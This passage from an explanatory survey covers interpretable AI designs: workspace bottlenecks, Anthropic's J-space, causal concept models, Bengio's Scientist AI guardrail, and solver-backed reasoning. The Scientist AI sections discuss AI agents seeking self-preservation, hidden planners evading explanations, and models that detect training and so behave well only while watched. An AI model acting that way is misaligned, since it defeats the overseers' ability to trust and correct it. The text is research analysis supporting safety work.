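Five slots worked much better than pairwise links, but two were worse than having no workspace and ten were hardly better. A limit can help, but the useful range was narrow, and a designer would have to find it by trial.

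Other gains were smaller. In a video task, the network had to identify which square of a 6 × 6 grid held a hidden object. A standard transformer was right 70.8% of the time and the best workspace version 71.3%, a difference about as large as the reported variation in the results. To test transfer, Goyal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then on another, for 36 pairs. The median score with a workspace was 1.13 times that of recurrent independent mechanisms on the first game and 1.11 times on the second.

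Liu and colleagues trained one network to predict movements in a grid with five objects, then tested it on grids with three or two. They trained another to add numbers followed by 500 blank steps, then tested it with 1,000. The codebook versions did better in both cases. On eight Atari games, a prediction counted as a success if the predicted next state was closer to the true one than to any other. The codebook raised the success rate from 14% to 30% in Pong, but only from 92% to 95% in Boxing. The paper claims a statistically significant improvement in six games, but its table shows only five with p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

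They also tested transformers on questions about coloured shapes, this time without changing the conditions:

| Model | Questions about one object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 97.8% | 76.0% | 57.3% |
| Codebook, 1 segment | 98.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Codebook, 8 segments | 98.8% | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| Codebook, 16 segments | 98.0% | 84.0% | 61.3% |

The gain was largest for questions about several objects, which fits the idea that the codebook improves communication. However, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which communication mattered and its content could be described in discrete terms. They acknowledge that the method can't help if the modules have little to exchange, and that the codes may not express everything the task needs.

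The theory supports a weaker claim than the experiments do. It bounds the difference between a message's average effect in the training examples and its true average effect. For the 72-bit channel, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 5% of the largest possible effect. For the original 256 numbers, the bound is 34% plus a term for noise. But the proof assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't explain the experiments' success with fewer objects or longer gaps.

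### Reusable modules and separate causes

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, explain why a narrow channel might help. Suppose one module can detect a fire by smell and another by sight. If both must report through the same small channel, they need a common way of representing "there is a fire". Other modules can then respond without knowing where the report came from, and engineers could replace one detector with another. The system could also handle combinations of modules that never occurred in training.

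Goyal and Bengio also make a causal argument. They think that people can usually describe a change in the world in a sentence because the world consists of largely independent mechanisms. Locking a door in a labyrinth, for example, may completely change the best route, but it changes only one fact about the labyrinth. A network with one module per mechanism would need to update only the module for the mechanism that changed. In a scene of bouncing balls, each ball follows its own path until it hits something, and only then does its module need information about another ball.

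The experiments support parts of this argument. With five slots, the modules separated the balls well, and the Atari agents transferred more of what they had learned. But separating balls is easier than discovering causes, and neither team moved a trained module into another system to test the prediction about replacing modules. Goyal and Bengio say only that easier swapping may explain why codebooks help.

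A narrow channel also doesn't guarantee a common code. With 512 codes available, the smell module could use code 17 for fire and the sight module code 203, and a receiving module could learn to treat them alike. Separate codes are a disadvantage only when codes are scarce, so the argument that a narrow channel leads to a common code depends on how tight the limit is compared with what the modules need to exchange.

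### Countable but not readable

An auditor of the 72-bit channel can record every message exactly, as eight numbers between 1 and 512, and can replace one code with another to see how the output changes. A single message is too small to contain a photograph or a page of text.

They don't know what the codes mean. They could try to compile a dictionary by noting the situations in which each code appears. If each segment's meaning were independent of the others, the dictionary would need 8 × 512 = 4,096 entries, which is a lot of work but possible. If the meaning depends on the whole combination, there are 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, messages to interpret.

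The list of 112 bird concepts has a larger capacity, but an auditor at least knows what each bit is supposed to mean. A 72-bit message can still conceal a lot of information. Identifying a species takes about 7.6 bits, so a single message could identify nine birds.

Goyal and colleagues describe the division of labour in one of their models as more interpretable. Their maps show which module was active for each pixel of an image, but not what it wrote to the workspace. One module handled the digits near the centre of each column, and two others handled different parts of the background.

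Goyal and Bengio expect the contents of a workspace to be easier to put into words. They propose training a system on language together with what the language refers to, so that the system learns a simple mapping between its high-level variables and ordinary phrases without people having to label every variable. They expect the mapping to lose some information, because much of what people know is hard to express in words. The 2021 designs did not tie their messages to words in this way.

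### A workspace that nobody designed

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a readable workspace had developed in the company's Claude language models without anyone building it in. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

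Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the internal numbers at one layer affects the final layer. Averaging this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. For internal numbers h, the lens scores every word in the vocabulary with

softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W, the model's final step, turns them into word scores. The averaging picks out patterns that generally prepare the model to use a word, rather than patterns that happened to produce it in one text. The space of combinations of a few such patterns is called the *J-space*.

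Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. In one, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the computation, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. So several parts of the network used the same representation, which is the kind of reuse that Goyal and Bengio hoped a narrow channel would produce.

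The J-space contains a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models. It also released code and invited outside comments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is a small reproduction on an open model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) reports that the findings were still developing in May and June, partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote the paper. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the brain model that inspired the work.

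The result weakens the case for imposing a workspace just to obtain shared, reusable representations, since ordinary training can produce them. It also suggests that large language models have an advantage over the small modular networks of 2021. Because language models learn from human text and produce words, researchers can use the models' own vocabulary to name their internal patterns, which they can't do with a network that predicts bouncing balls.

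But most processing bypasses the J-space, so it is not a bottleneck. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Information about the language was also available elsewhere in the network, so an auditor who saw only the J-space would have wrongly predicted a continuation in French.

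In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete view of the workspace. Because it is designed to find patterns linked to words, it is expected that those patterns have readable names. The finding that changing them changes the model's reasoning is more informative.

A structure that emerges from training can change with more training. Before Claude learned to act as an assistant, its J-space mostly reflected what it needed to predict the next text. Afterwards, it also contained reactions such as "WARNING" when a user mentioned a dangerous dose of medication. Gurnee and colleagues also developed a training method that puts words such as "honest" and "integrity" into the J-space. An auditor would therefore have to recheck the lens after each round of training, whereas a codebook's 72-bit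 limit stays the same unless someone changes the architecture. Bengio's later safety proposal, which the next section covers, relies on explicit causal hypotheses rather than on readable ones emerging from training.

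## Causal models as the structured part: causal concept graphs and the Scientist AI proposal

In a standard concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds straight into the answer and no concept affects another. This can mislead anyone who reads the model as causal. If a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a reader might conclude that cough medicine lowers the risk of cancer. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and arranges the concepts in a causal graph instead. A neural network still processes the image or record, but the model predicts each effect from its causes.

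### How a correction spreads

Take four concepts. Smoking causes bronchitis and lung cancer, and both of these cause breathlessness. With invented weights, the model might compute:

- bronchitis = 0.6 × smoker
- lung cancer = 0.1 × smoker
- breathlessness = 0.8 × bronchitis + 0.5 × lung cancer

Suppose the network gives "smoker" a score of only 0.2 for a patient who does smoke. A doctor corrects this, then asks what would happen if treatment cured the patient's bronchitis:

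| Step | Smoker | Bronchitis | Lung cancer | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| Set smoker to 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Also set bronchitis to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In a standard bottleneck, setting "smoker" to 1 would change only that score. The scores for bronchitis and lung cancer would stay at 0.12 and 0.02 because the encoder computed them separately, so the doctor would have to correct them too.

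Setting bronchitis to 0 leaves "smoker" at 1, since curing bronchitis doesn't turn anyone into a non-smoker. This is right for a treatment, but it wastes information when the doctor is only correcting a wrong value. Learning that a patient has bronchitis makes it more likely that they smoke, but these models pass corrections only from causes to effects, so correcting "bronchitis" doesn't change "smoker".

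### A path around the concepts

The weights in a real model of this kind are not fixed. For each concept V_i with causes V_j, the model computes

V_i = Σⱼ θᵢⱼVⱼ, with θᵢ = rᵢ(Uᵢ)

Here U_i is a list of numbers that the encoder produces from the input, and r_i is a small network that turns the list into weights. Every step is a simple weighted sum, but the weights can differ for every patient. De Felice and colleagues prove that such a model can approximate any function, whatever the model's graph. Two patients with identical concept values can therefore get different answers, as they can with an unlabelled side channel.

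The table gives accuracy in per cent. Asia is a set of artificial medical records used to test predictions of breathlessness. For the second column, the researchers removed some of Asia's concepts.

| Model | Asia | Asia, fewer concepts | Faces | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 71.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 80.0 |
| Standard bottleneck, linear | 71.2 | 56.0 | 71.1 | 56.8 | 76.6 |
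| Concept embedding model | 71.1 | 69.7 | 74.7 | 56.2 | 80.1 |
| Causal bottleneck | 71.4 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 80.5 |

The causal model is about as accurate as the opaque one in most columns. With fewer concepts, it lost only 0.6 points, while the standard bottleneck lost 15.2. De Felice and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the extra numbers, which carry leftover information from the input. The graph adds structure to the concepts, but some information still reaches the prediction without passing through them.

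In one test of the causal graph, every odd digit in the training images was green, but in the test images every even digit was green. All the models failed to tell odd from even. When the researchers supplied the correct digit, the causal model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, because its graph had no arrow from colour to parity.

The other test simulates a biased hiring manager. "Attractive" affects "qualified", which affects "should be hired". If someone fixes "qualified" by hand, attractiveness should no longer matter. Its measured effect fell to zero in the causal model but remained at 11.8% and 21.9% in two standard bottlenecks. The effect is zero because "qualified" lies on the graph's only path from "attractive" to "should be hired". However, the weights for "should be hired" still come from the photograph, so an attractive face could influence the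 decision through them. The test could not detect this because it changed the "attractive" concept without changing the face.

### Where the graph comes from

Records alone often don't show which way an arrow points. If smokers have bronchitis more often than other people, the records fit an arrow in either direction. De Felice and colleagues therefore run a search algorithm that finds links in the data and leaves the doubtful directions open. A language model with access to relevant documents then chooses the direction of each open link by majority over ten attempts. It can also delete a link, as it did with the one between colour and parity.

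On Sachs, a network with 17 true links, the language model reduced wrong links from 17 to 7. But on Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 true links, it corrected none of the 22 errors. The Sachs benchmark was published in 2005 and Hailfinder in 1996, so its training data may have included them. The model might do worse on a problem that nobody has written about.

A wrong graph is hard to notice because the model can be just as accurate with it. De Felice and colleagues found similar accuracy with the learned graphs and the true ones, and their proof about approximating any function holds for every graph. If the arrow between smoking and bronchitis pointed the wrong way, predictions might be just as accurate, but the model would imply that treating bronchitis makes people stop smoking. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that someone could choose a wrong graph on purpose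 to hide bias. In the hiring example, leaving out the arrow from "attractive" would make the measured effect zero from the start.

Causal concept graph models learn their causal graph together with the rest of the network. The model first estimates every concept from the input, then predicts each one again from the estimates of the others. Training removes weak links and penalises loops. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) report that the design matches the accuracy of opaque models and benefits from corrections to intermediate steps.

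A causal concept graph is meant to show how a model reasons, which may differ from how the world works. For example, a model could predict heart attacks well by reasoning from lung cancer to smoking to heart attack, although lung cancer doesn't cause smoking. An auditor can use such a graph to work out what the model would predict if someone changed a concept, but a doctor who wants to know what would happen to the patient needs a graph that gets the causes of the disease right.

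### The Scientist AI proposal

A concept graph covers one task and a fixed list of variables. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a far more general system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. They worry that systems trained to imitate people or to earn rewards may come to pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. Their "Scientist AI" combines a *world model*, which generates theories that explain the data, with an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

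The system would not commit to its favourite theory. It would weigh them all by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term, the *prior*, is the theory's probability before any data, and it favours theories with short descriptions. Suppose there are two theories about a new solvent:

- "Harmless" has a prior of 0.75 and gives the data a probability of 0.3, and 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225.
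- "Toxic" has a prior of 0.25 and gives the data a probability of 0.1, and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

Dividing by the total of 0.25 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If a toxic solvent would injure someone with probability 0.5, the overall risk of injury is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would report no risk.

In this scheme the world model sends theories and their probabilities to the inference machine, which returns a probability for each question. People could in principle read everything that passes between the two components.

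### The 2026 design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the idea in mathematical detail. The theories are now causal models over a huge set of true-or-false statements. No computer could go through all these models, so a neural network called the *Predictor* estimates the resulting probabilities directly. Q(y | x) is its estimate of the probability that statement y is true, given x.

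Another network, the *Explainer*, suggests statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor judges how likely each is, and the system averages over the possibilities. With one suggested statement z, the calculation is

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) Q(y | x, not z)

If z is "the solvent is toxic", this gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5%, as before. The statements can accompany the answer as an explanation, much like a proof sketch.

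The causal models define the probabilities that training aims for, but they are not a component that an outsider could inspect. The two working parts, the Explainer and the Predictor, are both neural networks, and an outsider can read only the statements and probabilities they exchange. The Predictor can also answer without consulting the Explainer, in which case there are no intermediate statements to read.

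In the training data, a step called *contextualisation* separates what people say from what is true. For example, "the manufacturer wrote that the solvent is safe" counts as an observation, but whether the solvent is safe remains an open question. The Explainer has to include the solvent being safe among the possible explanations of what the manufacturer wrote. The aim is a Predictor that can explain why a company might make such a claim, including to increase sales, without learning to imitate the company.

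The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Ordinary code, called the *scaffold*, selects which of the Predictor's answers to release and may call other tools.

### Guarding other agents

As a guardrail, the system would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause specified harms, and block the action if the risk was too high. A later section covers gatekeepers that demand a proof instead of a probability. In the 2026 design, the test compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, p₁, with the probability if it stays silent, p₀. It withholds the answer if

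log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

People choose the threshold α. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 3% (a log-odds difference of 1.12) and release one that raised it from 1% to 2% (0.70). It would also release an answer that raised the risk from 30% to 50% (0.85), so a threshold of this kind may also need a cap on absolute risk.

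Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Suppose depositors stay calm if the system gives their bank a 10% chance of failing, but rush to withdraw their money if it says 90%. Either forecast could come true. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the system could make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. The 2026 version treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, like moving the barometer needle, and looks for a value q that is still right after publication:

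q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

If several values qualify, the scaffold selects among them using written rules that people can audit, and the Predictor does not influence which future comes about.

### Can useful theories be readable?

A statement in plain words can still mean something different from what people think it means, as concepts can in a reasoning shortcut. For example, the Predictor might use "the solvent is toxic" to mean "experts would call the solvent toxic". The two meanings fit the same data wherever the experts are right.

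Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement has to fit everything it helps to explain, including measurements, translations, and conflicting claims by many authors. A hidden second meaning would make the theory longer, and the prior assigns lower probability to longer theories. They describe this as a premise to check by experiment. One suggested test is to ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say, then compare the answers.

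The reply is fairly convincing for solvents, which laboratories can measure. It is weaker for the intentions of people or AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues class as unobservable but which a guardrail will often need to judge.

Some knowledge may not fit into statements. Getting a model to report what it has represented internally is a general problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Bengio and colleagues concede that they have solved only part of it. They argue that a hidden planner inside the Predictor would either show up in the explanations or have to distort many probabilities consistently, which training penalises. When the Predictor answers without an explanation, only the second of these safeguards, the training penalty, applies.

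The data can include the fact that someone called torture wrong, but Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system will converge on moral truth. People would therefore have to define the harms a guardrail checks for as events that either happen or don't.

### Will the probabilities be right?

Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for a problem of this size, so the design depends on a good approximation. It requires a training objective whose single best solution is the exact probabilities. In principle, more computing power should then bring the Predictor closer to them. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes a Scientist AI safer as it grows, whereas current systems seem to become more prone to deception.

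They also prove that, with training, the Predictor will rarely make confident mistakes, such as assigning a probability above 95% to a statement whose exact probability is below 90%. But the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor's estimates ever closer to the exact probabilities for the questions people ask. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the difficult part, showing that training does this, remains open. The proof also allows overconfidence on rare questions, and the most dangerous requests may well be rare.

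To account for limited computing power, the Scientist AI proposal calls for wide safety margins and for giving no answer when the approximation is poor. This caution is reasonable, but a guardrail that often gives no answer would delay a lot of harmless work.

Even the exact probabilities could be misleading. If nothing in the data suggests that the solvent is toxic, the correct Bayesian estimate of the risk is low, and a perfect Predictor would let it through. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate question that their theorems don't answer.

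### Can a predictor stay without goals?

A system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail is more likely to be correct if the forecast itself causes the failure. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Training uses a fixed dataset. If the bank later fails, the failure may be recorded in a future model's training data, but it can't be used to score the current model. The rule also applies to developers, so a company would break it by releasing two versions and keeping the one with better results.

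Chance could still produce a dangerous Predictor. The main safety theorem limits this probability:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, counting all possible Predictors. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

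Those numbers are invented, and the case for small R and C rests on plausibility. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many false "safe" judgements that fit together, and that training doesn't reward finding such a combination. If a plan had to pass 20 checks and each wrongly passed it one time in ten, independently of the others, all 20 would wrongly pass it with probability 10⁻²⁰. But a neural network's errors are not independent, because it uses the same internal features for related questions, and one bad feature could make it misjudge all 20. C includes any such tendency that training reinforces, so how reassuring the bound is depends on the estimate of C.

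The theorem covers only goals hidden in the Predictor. It does not cover misuse, adversarial prompts, interactions between several Predictors, scattered errors that serve no hidden goal, or agents built on top of the Predictor. If the scaffold calls an untrusted agent, the whole system can pursue goals even if the Predictor has none, so anyone assessing the system would have to examine the scaffold as carefully as the network.

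### What exists so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero's initial funding was $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million.

LawZero's main publication since then is the safety argument of July 2026. Its research page also lists a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal numbers at one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some of these disturbances are common in training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. If so, its good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence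 of how it behaves later, which is a reason to want guarantees that come from the design.

None of these works reports a trained Scientist AI or a test of its guardrail on a real agent. Contextualisation has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, although Bengio and colleagues think that adapting an existing language model could provide early evidence. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

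At the launch, Bengio said the plan was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He also said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. By that standard, a small demonstration could show that the method works but could not safely supervise the strongest agents.

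## Language models that hand problems to a solver or proof checker

A logic solver works out what follows from a set of formulas, and a proof checker confirms that every step of a proof obeys the rules. Neither accepts ordinary English as input, but a language model can translate a question into formulas for them.

This translation step is called *formalisation*. A solver gives definite answers, unlike the Predictor in the Scientist AI proposal, which estimates probabilities. But the solver's answers are about the formulas, so they can be wrong about the original problem if the formalisation is wrong.

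### From a question to a proof

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three stages. A language model translates the problem into formulas, a solver derives an answer from them, and an interpreter turns the result into ordinary language. The choice of solver depends on the type of problem. For example, Z3 handles constraints such as "Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios", while Prover9 handles statements that use "all" and "some".

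If a mistake in the formulas stops the solver from running, the language model receives the solver's error message and tries again, up to a set number of times. This fixes mistakes in syntax more than mistakes in meaning, because a formula that runs but misrepresents the problem produces no error message. Pan and colleagues therefore guarantee the reasoning only if the formalisation is correct.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses Prover9 for every problem. The language model produces ten translations, the prover discards those with syntax errors, and LINC returns the most common answer among the rest. Voting corrects occasional mistakes but not those the model makes most of the time.

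In LINC, the prover receives only the formulas. In Logic-LM, a second language model call sometimes writes up the solver's result, so an error can enter after the solver has finished. People who know the notation can read the formulas, but the interface isn't narrow, because the language model can write any number of them. If it adds a premise that wasn't in the question, the prover will use it like any other.

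### One puzzle, translated twice

Suppose a question contains three sentences: only staff have keys, Noor is not on the staff, and Omar is on the staff. A correct translation is:

- ∀x (Key(x) → Staff(x)), meaning that anyone who has a key is on the staff
- ¬Staff(Noor)
- Staff(Omar)

Prover9 tests a statement by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. To test "Noor does not have a key", it assumes that she has one. The first formula then implies that she is on the staff, which contradicts the second, so she has no key. For Omar, neither assuming that he has a key nor assuming that he doesn't leads to a contradiction, because the sentences don't include a rule that all staff have keys. The prover reports his case as uncertain.

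Suppose the language model reverses the arrow in the first formula and writes ∀x (Staff(x) → Key(x)), which means all staff have keys. The other two formulas stay the same.

| Translation of "only staff have keys" | Does Noor have a key? | Does Omar have a key? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has a key is on the staff | No, proved | Uncertain |
| All staff have keys | Uncertain | Yes, proved |

The proof validly concludes that Omar has a key from the premises that he is on the staff and that all staff have keys. The only mistake came before the proof began, so any other proof checker would accept the proof too.

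The pipeline makes this mistake fairly easy to find. A person can compare one formula with one sentence, reverse the arrow and run the prover again. If a language model had reached the same answer by reasoning in words, the steps it wrote down might not be the ones it used. Checking a contract with 300 clauses, though, would take 300 such comparisons by someone who can read logic.

Other mistranslations lose information. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The formulas left out the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. In another case, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover couldn't derive that the politician was German.

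### What the prover contributed in 2023

Olausson and colleagues tested the pipeline on two sets of problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. FOLIO contains problems that experts wrote in natural-sounding English. ProofWriter contains computer-generated problems in short, regular sentences, with up to five steps of deduction and many more premises than FOLIO's.

On ProofWriter, GPT-4 with the prover was right 98.3% of the time, 26 percentage points more than when it reasoned step by step in words. The older GPT-3.5 reached 96.4% with the prover, but without it did no better than chance on problems that needed more than one step.

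The formulas alone did not produce this gain. In one comparison, the language model wrote the formulas and then answered the question itself, without the prover, and did no better than when it answered directly.

Results on FOLIO were less favourable. The small open model StarCoder+ improved from 41.8% to 56.0% with the prover, but GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% when reasoning in words, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two methods made different mistakes. With the prover, GPT-4 missed more of the statements that were definitely true or false, but it was more often right when it answered true or false. When reasoning in words, it sometimes called a claim false after finding no evidence for it.

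### How often the formulas run, and how often they are right

A formula can fail to run, or run and give the wrong answer. Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 38% of StarCoder+'s translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures both kinds of failure for GPT-4 with three target languages. PrOntoQA is another set of computer-generated problems, and LogicalDeduction contains puzzles about ordering objects.

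| Target language | PrOntoQA: runs | Right if it runs | ProofWriter: runs | Right if it runs | LogicalDeduction: runs | Right if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | 87.8% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 79.5% | 74.3% | 42.0% |
| First-order logic | 98.6% | 99.6% | 97.8% | 96.9% | 32.0% | 88.8% |
| Boolean constraints | 65.2% | 96.9% | 68.3% | 78.0% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Model chooses the language | 98.8% | 100% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 94.3% | 95.6% |

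The best target language varies with the problem. First-order logic suits chains of "all" and "if" statements, but only a third of the ordering puzzles ran in it. Logic programming did worse on those puzzles, and more dangerously, because three quarters of them ran but more than half of those gave a wrong answer. Letting GPT-4 pick the language for each problem largely solved this.

The overall accuracies that Wang and colleagues report are harder to interpret. For first-order logic on the ordering puzzles the figure is 42%, which is what a system would score if it guessed among five options whenever a formula failed to run:

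0.32 × 88.75% + 0.68 × 20% = 42%

On this reading, about a third of the correct answers were guesses without a proof. A system that people use for its proofs should give no answer in those cases.

A wrong formula can still lead to the right answer, so even "right if it runs" overstates how faithful the translations are. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compared formulas written by three small open models with reference translations. It introduced a test, LongFaithCheck, with long sentences that contain seven to ten logical properties or relations. Of 3,000 translations, 1,712 (57%) were well formed and could run, and 692 of those (about 40%) had the right meaning. That is 23% of all translations, compared with between 66% and 74% on three older benchmarks with simpler sentences.

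Software can prevent most syntax errors by blocking any word or symbol that the target language doesn't allow at that point. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, did this for yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. The share of questions left unanswered fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, although some of the improvement may come from a different translation model. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.5%, still below the 60.6% the language model scored by reasoning in words. Chen attributes most of this gap to translations that get the meaning wrong. One premise might use "1519" and another "16th century", which the solver can't compare.

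### Saying the same thing differently

A solver treats "student" and "pupil" as unrelated unless a formula connects them. Suppose the premises are that every student has a library card and that Mia is a pupil. A literal translation gives Student(x) → Card(x) and Pupil(Mia), from which the solver cannot derive that Mia has a library card.

Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they repeat the same words. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reworded five of these benchmarks using synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures. Human raters gave the rewordings between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, reasoning and answer. The table gives the share of problems for which the translated formulas produced the right answer, averaged over six combinations of benchmark and solver.

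| Translator | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, with a table of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0% | 36.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4 | 87.7% | 57.5% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 48.8% | 80.1% |

Most of GPT-4's additional errors were formulas that ran but gave the wrong result. The ordering puzzles were an exception because their solver requires the translator to declare every variable before using it, so a second name for the same object often stopped the program. Requiring declarations can therefore expose some mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

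In a smaller test, Li and colleagues made at most two changes per problem. Replacing a name with a pronoun or an indirect description lowered GPT-4's accuracy the most, by about 27 percentage points. Synonyms lowered it by about 22 points.

Telling the models to use the same symbol for the same concept, with examples, made no significant difference. The last column of the table shows a method that worked better, in which the model keeps an explicit list of expressions and their symbols as it translates, noting, for example, that "student" and "the pupil" both become Student. It revises earlier formulas when the list changes. An auditor can also read the list. A small open model, Llama-3-8B, often failed to follow the procedure from examples alone and needed extra training. In a manual check of errors on reworded ProofWriter problems, about half disappeared because the symbols had become consistent.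 Most of the rest came from mistakes about how the statements relate logically.

### Checking the translation itself

One way to check a formula is to ask another language model whether it matches the sentence. Clark and Katz tried this on LongFaithCheck, where half of the formulas were correct and the others each contained one deliberate change, such as a reversed arrow or an extra "not". The best of their three small models accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones.

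*Round-trip* checking translates the formula back into English, then into logic again, and compares the result with the original. When the three models decided by majority vote, this check rejected 98.8% of the wrong formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones. In principle, it will also confirm a mistake if a model reads "only staff have keys" as "all staff have keys" in both directions.

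FOL-Proof, the checker that Clark and Katz built, doesn't rely on a language model for its verdict. It parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, and derives the meanings that the grammar allows. "Every student read a book" has two, because the students may have read different books or all the same one. Fixed rules turn each meaning into a formula ψ. For the language model's formula φ, Z3 then looks for any situation that satisfies

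¬(φ ↔ ψ)

If no situation makes one formula true and the other false, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies φ. If it has searched all the sentence's meanings and none matches φ, it rejects φ. If the search is incomplete, or the rules don't cover the sentence's structure, it gives no verdict.

FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 LongFaithCheck formulas correctly. Clark and Katz then put it between a translator and a solver, and allowed an answer only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise.

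| Benchmark | First formula that runs: questions answered correctly | Accuracy when it answers | Certified formulas only: questions answered correctly | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

Certification removed every wrong answer, but on ProofWriter it left three quarters of the questions unanswered, because a single uncertified premise blocks the whole problem. Asking the model to repair rejected formulas helps only partly. When Clark and Katz told a model what was wrong with 500 of them, it fixed 22.8% within three attempts, compared with 4.8% when it tried again without that feedback. Showing it the grammar's own formulas raised the share fixed to 62.6%, but the model could then copy an answer instead of translating.

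The perfect scores come from benchmarks with controlled language, and each benchmark needed its own settings, which Clark and Katz developed with the help of a language model. A certificate establishes only that the formula matches a reading the grammar allows, which may not be the one the writer intended. In five LongFaithCheck cases, FOL-Proof certified sentences of the form "some A is not P" as "no A is P", a reading the grammar permits but few people would mean.

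Checking one sentence at a time leaves other gaps. Both of Harry's premises could pass, because the missing fact that he is a person isn't part of either. FOL-Proof also doesn't recognise synonyms, so it would not certify Student as a translation of "pupil". It could certify Student in one sentence and Pupil in the next, and the solver would then fail to connect them. Combining FOL-Proof with the symbol list of Li and colleagues would require checking the list separately.

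### A language model as the judge of basic facts

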